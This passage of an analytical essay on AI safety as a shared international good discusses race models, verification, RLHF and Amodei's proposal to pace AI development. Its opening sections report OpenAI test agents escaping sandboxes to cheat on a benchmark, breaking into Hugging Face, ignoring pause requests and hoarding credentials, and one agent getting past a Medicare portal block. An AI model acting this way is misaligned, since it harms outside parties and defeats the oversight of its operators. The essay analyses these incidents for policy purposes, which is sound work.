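
In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep the models off the internet. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test by finding the answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

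The agents held these discussions on a message board they improvised without permission, where agents working on different tasks shared discoveries and divided up work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

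An earlier case came to light in September. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that OpenAI told his government nothing until 10 September. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

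Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had any part in these tests or tasks, so neither could have made the agents safer. This supports the claim that one developer's failure can harm others, and in the Australian case the harm crossed a border. But Australia is a close ally of the United States. If an American agent had done the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have mistaken the accident for espionage, turning a failure of AI safety into a security crisis between rivals.

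The incidents provide less evidence about the catastrophes that concern Ord. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human ordered. That claim is well supported, but it doesn't follow that AI systems will try to take power from people. These agents were after test answers, and Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also coordinated badly, disrupting each other's work, ignoring requests to pause and sometimes following other agents' instructions without question. OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have.

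In one finding that does bear on the larger worry, some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted that capable systems would gather such resources whatever their final goal, because access helps with almost anything. The agents' behaviour looks like a small example, though their operators could still shut the tests down once they noticed.

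Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's account is not especially flattering to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the board's significance, and the tests resumed.

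### Methods, tests, people and habits

Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's rules to AI safety and find that different parts follow different rules. The table extends their analysis to the main requirements for protection against misaligned AI.

| What protection requires | Does use by one party leave less for others? | Could sharing it strengthen a rival? | What decides how much there is |
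|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for aligning AI | No | Often, because many also make AI more useful | The best single effort |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | No | Sometimes, if a test reveals how to bring out dangerous abilities | Mostly the sum of everyone's work |
| Safety researchers and computing power | Yes | Yes | The sum |
| Safeguards in daily use | No | Rarely | The least careful developer |

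Only one laboratory needs to discover an alignment method. Goods like this, which depend on the single best effort, are called best-shot goods, and Blomquist and colleagues give advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as an example. Hirshleifer found that voluntary groups fall furthest short in providing best-shot goods. But the largest developers may pay for alignment research on their own, because they want control over their products. It is less certain whether a method that works on one company's models would work on everyone else's.

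Contributions to evaluation add up, because more testers find more problems. Contributions of researchers and computing power also add up, but these resources are rival. A researcher working at one laboratory isn't working at another, and a chip running a safety experiment isn't training the next model. A government that recruits safety researchers from abroad may make its own systems safer and other countries' systems less safe. Those countries could still read what the researchers published, so they would mostly lose help with the daily work of checking and repairing particular systems.

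Safeguards come closest to a weakest-link good. Suppose five developers can build systems capable of causing a global catastrophe. Over the next decade, four of them each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and the fifth, which skips most precautions, has a 20 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 23 per cent. If the careful four reduced their own risks to zero, everybody would still face a 20 per cent risk. If the fifth instead became as careful as the others, the total would fall to about 5 per cent.

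A better method does nothing for this total until the fifth developer uses it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, so the number of links is growing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some incidents may persist even though established technical practice could prevent them, and that better tools alone do little to spread good habits. OpenAI's missed warnings fit this pattern, because somebody had already seen the problem.

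*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives one explanation for why a developer would skip a safeguard it knows about. In its simple model of two rival economies, each side's security equals its own AI capability minus a constant times the other's, much like the states in Grieco's formula. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, each side does as little of it as it can. The result depends on this assumption, and the best-known alignment method had the opposite effect on capability.

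### A safety method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that has learned to predict text. People look at pairs of its answers and choose the better one. The company then trains a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). Hirshleifer's alternative model of war uses the same kind of formula. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 per cent predicted chance of being chosen. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

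If the people rating a model's answers prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse. If they prefer clear, accurate and relevant answers, it learns to give those too, because both kinds of answer raise the same score. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without this training. Later that year the method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT.

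*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance. The paper adds that models trained with RLHF remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Blomquist and colleagues call the wider problem of safety work advancing capability a "safety-capability paradox", or safety-capability entanglement. Safety can also depend on capability, since some safety measures only work if the developer already has advanced AI. Blomquist and colleagues think tools such as monitors for harmful content, shutdown mechanisms and incident-handling procedures are easy to separate from capability, but research on alignment and on supervising systems too complex for people to check is much harder to separate. Entanglement also lets companies present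 ordinary improvements as safety work, a practice that critics call safety-washing.

A safety method that also makes AI systems better spreads more easily among developers but is harder for rival governments to share. Developers adopted RLHF without a treaty because it improved their products, which even those with no interest in safety wanted. But a government that gave such a method to a rival would also be helping it build a better AI system. A method with no commercial value would be safer to share, but careless developers would be less likely to use it. When governments distrust each other, the most useful safety methods would therefore be easy for developers to adopt and do little to improve AI systems beyond making them safer.

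### Aligned with whom?

RLHF trains a model to follow the preferences of whoever rates its answers. A company may hire raters who reward honesty and caution, but an army could hire raters who reward obedience to its officers. More generally, a government that can rely on its AI systems can put them to serious use against other governments. So alignment research may pass the threat test when it prevents an AI from escaping, but fail it when it makes AI a dependable weapon.

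Suppose a military AI system would benefit country A by 50 units, and losing control of it would harm A by 1,000. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, A would expect to lose 50 by deploying the system, so it does not. If a new alignment method cuts the chance to 1 per cent, A expects to gain 40 and deploys the system. Country B then faces a new weapon and a small risk of a disaster that A had been avoiding. But if A had been reckless enough to deploy the system anyway, the same method would have cut B's risk of disaster by nine-tenths.

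The objection therefore holds only if fear of losing control is keeping governments from using AI against each other, much as fear of retaliation keeps them from using nuclear weapons. There is some evidence that such fear restrains companies. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs. It is much less clear that generals would be as patient in a crisis.

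Defenders of sharing reply that unreliable technology is a poor form of arms control. It restrains only governments that judge the danger correctly, and an overconfident government would expose everyone to an accident. They can also point to the early 1960s, when, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks gave Soviet leaders firmer control over their warheads, which made Americans safer too. The analogy is imperfect because the Soviet Union already had the warheads, while some of the AI systems in question don't exist yet.

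An aligned AI need not obey every order. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help anyone launch an unprovoked attack or seize power illegally. That would make the technology less threatening if everyone used the same version, but a government could commission a military version without the refusals, and its rivals would struggle to tell which version it was using.

A government could also use obedient AI against its own people. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and a regime with obedient AI would depend on them less. That could help it stay in power permanently, and Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Research on keeping AI under human control is worth sharing even with an enemy, but it could still lead to this outcome.

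### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall, Bengio and 20 co-authors ask which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without giving too much away. They point out that some cooperation already happens. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign authors.

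The paper identifies four ways cooperation could go wrong. Joint safety research could make AI everywhere more capable, or help the rival more than oneself. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. A partner could also use its access to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then considers four areas of work in light of these dangers.

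| Area | An example | A danger of working on it with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about chip designs or a data centre's security |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting AI incidents | A state could steer the standards to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build dangerous systems or could tamper with it |
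| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The work could expose secrets or show how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification mechanisms and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification mostly confirms what a party has already claimed. An evaluation might try to discover what data a model was trained on, whereas a verifier checks whether the model matches a stated dataset. Rivals can also agree beforehand on exactly what a check may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main danger is that a partner could design a flaw into the method and later use it to fake compliance. To counter this, they suggest developing the method in public and paying people to find flaws in it.

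Sharing protocols carries little risk because all sides already know what is in them. Evaluations are harder to share because knowing how to test a model can mean knowing how to improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products. Joint tests for less sensitive failings, such as false or biased answers, would reveal much less.

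The ranking rests on expert judgement rather than experiment. The experts compared only the dangers of cooperation, not its benefits, and they do not advise rivals against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. They also left out alignment methods, which matter most for preventing a loss of control and are the most closely tied to capability. Some of the verification they favour is immature. They call existing formal proof methods inadequate for language models, and methods for checking how much computing power someone has used are at an early stage.

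Even so, verification is well suited to the weakest-link problem. It can show a careful developer that others are being careful too, and without that assurance the developer might think its own restraint is pointless. Verification can't make an AI system safe, though.

Work published in 2026 builds on this idea more than it tests it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with an international ban on some kinds of AI research. It takes no position on which research to ban, which is hard to decide because safety and capability research are entangled. An inspector looking at early work on RLHF, for example, could reasonably have classed it as both.

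*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause developing the most advanced AI. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster each month, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation can last through month 18.9, or through month 25.5 if both countries also do equal amounts of safety research and can verify each other's share. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the example's assumptions, but the model gives rivals a further reason to develop verification together, since cheaper checks would help them keep an agreement longer.

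*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, such as creating an international agency. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums as a first step. None of these works shows that scientists from rival states can develop a verification method together without leaking secrets. The closest precedent that Bucknall and colleagues cite is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests.

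## Can one country's lead in AI make everyone safer?

Joint work on verification needs a willing partner on the other side, and many people who fear misaligned AI do not expect to find one. They hope instead that a careful developer or country will get far enough ahead to stop and test its systems without being overtaken, and then use them to protect everyone else. That protection would be a shared good, but it depends on a lead that one side can hold only if the others are behind.

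### The case for a careful leader

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, develop AI quickly and "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Other countries would get a share of the benefits in return for backing the coalition. At best, the coalition's temporary lead would become a lasting one. He called this outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal.

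In a January 2026 essay, he argued that the lead mattered so much then because China was several years behind the United States in mass-producing the most advanced chips, and he expected the most powerful AI systems to arrive within those years. He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Semafor's summary, the essay says democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

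By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to use some of the lead to allow more caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the July break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous system might go wrong.

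His plan has three steps and does not involve halting training. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

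The lead is meant to make a slowdown feasible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. He therefore wants limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's better model.

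Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws including speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development completely. He still thought that stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also admitted that while the leading company can do most to pull the others towards better safety practices, being ahead "also accelerates the field".

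### How much of a lead?

A lead can mean a few months' head start or enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls the second a decisive strategic advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military dominance that a state could gain through AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its rivals in most contests, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome their nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating every missile submarine or building an effective missile shield.

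The first half of the careful-leader argument needs only a head start long enough for testing. The second half, protecting others, may need much more, because the leader must be able to stop a careless rival from building a dangerous system. A one-year head start does little to change what the leader can do to other countries, while a strategic monopoly fails the threat test completely. Rivals can't tell where between these two the leader will stop.

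### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how a lead affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

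Building a safe AI first is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who builds safe AI first, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by Δ, and both know it. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

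- It can stay behind. It then gets 1 − *e* if the leader's AI is safe, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then expects about *s* − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so in the paper's result it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or *s* = 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

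With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.25, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.8 without being overtaken. The follower then expects 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from staying behind and at most 0.6 from overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.9, the follower would expect 0.675 from staying behind and 0.7 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
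|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

A larger lead and lower enmity both make the outcome safer, but a policy can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose the leader starts in the second row and doubles its lead to 0.4 by cutting off its rival's supply of chips. If the rival decides that the leader means to dominate it, and its enmity rises to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Until safety reaches its maximum, a policy helps only if it multiplies the lead by more than it multiplies the enmity.

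This explains much of the disagreement over chip controls. Some people think China already sees an American victory as little better than a disaster, so they expect controls to add hardly any enmity and want the larger lead. Others think relations could become much worse, so they see more risk in the same policy. The enmity in the formula is the follower's, so a leader's confidence in its own good intentions makes the race safer only if the rival shares that confidence.

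If the two teams choose at the same time, Δ/*e* is only the safest of several stable outcomes. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.8 is stable, because the leader's choice depends on how many precautions it expects the follower to drop. If it expects the follower to drop all of them, the leader will lower its own level to 0.2. A level of 0.8 is most plausible when the leader chooses first and the follower can see that choice.

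### What the race model assumes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. When safety work also makes AI more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, it slows the leader less. They also assume that a disaster is equally bad for all the teams, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A country that expected to escape the worst of its rival's accident would have less reason to overtake.

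More important for the careful-leader argument, only the winner's safety affects the outcome in the model. A careless team that finishes a year later does no harm, because the race is over. This assumption is reasonable if the first AI is powerful enough to prevent disasters caused by later ones. If it isn't, even a cautious leader leaves the world exposed to the fifth developer in the earlier example, which skips most precautions.

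The model also implies that verification could increase the danger, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is taking precautions will often learn how close the race is as well. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows the capabilities and about 67 per cent if both know them. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

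### Rivals who won't wait

The follower in the model can only speed up or stay behind. Hendrycks and colleagues think a real rival government could also wreck the leader's project. The rival would have a reason to act early whether the leader lost control of a superintelligent system, which would endanger the rival's survival, or kept control, which would leave the rival at the leader's mercy.

A rival state could start by spying on the leading country's AI project, then have insiders or hackers quietly sabotage a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It could then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Building the data centre underground would not help much, because it could take three to five times as long and the site would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. In the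 early 1960s, the United States seriously considered similar action to cripple China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could delay superintelligence, much as secure second-strike forces discouraged nuclear attack. They reject a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, and a national crash programme to build superintelligence first because satellites would spot it and China would respond. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree to build data centres far from cities and not to fortify them, as the ABM Treaty restricted missile shields.

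If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, a larger lead stops adding safety at some point, because the more decisive the lead looks, the more a rival gains by attacking before it matures. The paper still recommends that states compete hard in the economy and in ordinary military uses of AI, but stop short of a bid for monopoly.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites two critics of MAIM, Michael Mazarr of RAND and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes the scheme would need before it met the conditions for deterrence. An obvious weakness is the trigger, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable but an AI project can turn from a useful product into a threat without any clear signal. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution.

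They favour cyberattacks that leave few traces, which makes this harder. They note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide such attacks. But a government that doesn't know it has been attacked cannot learn which line it crossed, and one whose training run fails on its own may suspect an attack. The standoff would also spread to existing disputes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from, more likely to end in war.

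### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race say the United States needs to build superintelligence first because whoever does so will be able to defeat any other state, including a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, Russia and China have strong reason to stop an American project by force.

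They consider three ways in which the United States might escape such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would not need to beat them. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might choose not to attack because they expected to win the race. That would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

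If the same premises hold, loss of control is more likely. Katzke and Futerman think that only a very sudden leap in AI ability could give one state a decisive advantage, because if progress were gradual, rivals would keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. Such a leap would also leave researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked.

They conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect and still give A enough confidence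 to hold back.

This result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever B did, and the situation would be the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that these supporters overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

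*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage and failure hurts everyone, but the competitors race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe, because the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. This makes sense if each side expects the other to go ahead anyway, since holding back would then not protect it. Katzke and Futerman would presumably answer that this is the bad equilibrium of their trust dilemma, and that verification is meant to get the two sides out of it.

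They concede that a state can sometimes be right to race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cares only about its own survival builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

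A more basic limit of *The Manhattan Trap* is that it responds only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States might pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Amodei's 2026 position is somewhere between the two, since he wants to slow down and stay ahead. How alarming that looks to Beijing depends on what he wants to be ahead in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it has to be, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

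### Replies to the call to slow down

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

The two governments that would have to agree on the last step were much less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and to shut China out of governing the technology. Amodei was offering to slow down but also asking for chip controls, and the newspaper focused on the controls. Such hostility matters in the race model. The two governments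 have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It may reduce enmity a little without weakening either side's position.

One serious argument against a slowdown is that the leader would lose its advantage. If it is two years ahead and works at half speed while its rival keeps going, its lead shrinks to one year after two years and disappears after four. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump for this sort of reason. A slowdown would also have drawbacks at home. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed a reply by David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, including how an 18-month pause would delay cancer cures and whether ordinary product liability would work instead. On the same programme, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make a limit on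 its pace hard to enforce.

Defenders of the plan can answer that a lead protects no one from misaligned AI unless the leading country uses it to take more time on safety. But taking that time shrinks the lead, so the plan needs either a rival that also slows down or a way to renew the lead, for which chip controls are the main candidate.

Other critics doubt that the people in front should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, is closer to the race model. It argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, others copy the racing as well as the example, which isn't worth it if the example isn't safe enough.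 Amodei's evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's example is mostly his own experience. He says that when recruits tell other companies which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies soon take an interest in it.

### Depending on the leader

If the strategy succeeds, and a careful country reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it, every other country, including its allies, will depend on how that country behaves. An American AI that could remove China's ability to retaliate could presumably remove Britain's or France's too, and British and French citizens have no vote in American elections. Even allies that trust the current American leader would have to consider how future leaders might use it.

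Katzke and Futerman think the leader's own citizens would be in a similar position, because the company, project director or security agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup far easier. They agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt whether the United States would still be democratic afterwards, since a race would push it to build the system quickly, in secret and without public debate. They think the AI would have to be able to refuse illegal orders, and they fear that a race would leave no time to work out how to build one that could.

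Amodei shares some of this worry. According to The Decoder, he describes the state in a June 2026 essay as both a legitimate protector and a possible apparatus of tyranny. In January he called for laws to protect civil liberties, great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and "guardrails for everyone". The evaluators he wants inside AI companies could report a company that hid what its models can do, but they would have no such access to a defence ministry that had taken over the same models.

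## Can defensive technology protect everyone without alarming rivals?

Countries that relied on a careful leader in AI would have to trust that leader to stay careful. Protective technology might require less trust, as long as researchers develop it before the danger arrives and anyone can copy it.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) made an early case for "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom thought that governments probably cannot stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could end humanity. But governments can influence how fast technologies develop, and sometimes in what order. For example, he wanted defences against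 self-replicating nanorobots in place before many countries could build the robots, and vaccines and sensors developed before new biological weapons.

Bostrom had national advantage in mind as well as shared protection. He thought a development that helps attack and defence equally was neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it. In that case it improves security by increasing "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". Every government considers itself responsible, so a rival could use the same argument to justify its own weapons research. But the article also recommends a gradual move away from unilateral strength towards an international security system that can prevent arms races.

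In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives a much older example from China's Warring States era. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg also reviews past bans on technology and concludes that none was completely effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which anyone could copy and send over the internet, and largely failed.

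### Safety, defence and substitutes

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a method for governments and funders. They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of each in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. The locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation belong here.
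- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. Seat belts and airbags protect people without changing how a car moves.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace a coal-fired power station.

Rivals have different reasons to care about each kind of technology. Solar panels give a country no military advantage over one that still burns coal, although the two may compete to sell panels. A safety technology that makes a weapon less prone to accidents can also make it more dependable and so more threatening to rivals, as with aligned military AI. Defensive technologies include missile shields, the standard example of protection that alarms rivals.

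The method requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to speed up or delay its arrival. Foresight often fails. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves along a steady trend, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell before anyone had built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

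Solar power shows that people can change the timing of a technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments have doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of the original (0.8 to the power of 10), so early buyers of expensive panels helped to make them cheap for everyone. Acting late may also be worthwhile. The original working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), states that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

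Protective work also has the advantage that one willing supporter may be enough. Suppose ten laboratories independently consider a dangerous experiment, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 89 per cent. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps when the project is good. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 89 per cent.

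But Sandberg expects the approach to fail in situations that are zero-sum, or that the parties believe are zero-sum. He compares it to a tug-of-war, in which both teams resist any pull along the rope but may not resist a pull sideways. New encryption that can withstand quantum computers is one of his clearest examples of protection in advance, because large quantum computers would break nearly all the encryption now in use. Yet even this encryption would be a loss for a spy agency that hoped to read foreign messages. A protection can therefore meet resistance even when it is good for nearly everyone.

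### Tools that do not depend on good owners

In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related philosophy called d/acc. His *d/acc* (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, but he adds that they should not concentrate power in an authority that decides for everyone else.

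He applies this to four fields. Physical defence includes power supplies and communications that keep working when international trade breaks down. Biological defence includes clean air and vaccines that any well-equipped hospital could make. Cyber defence protects computers. Information defence helps people judge what is true. For example, Community Notes on the social network X adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree both find the correction helpful.

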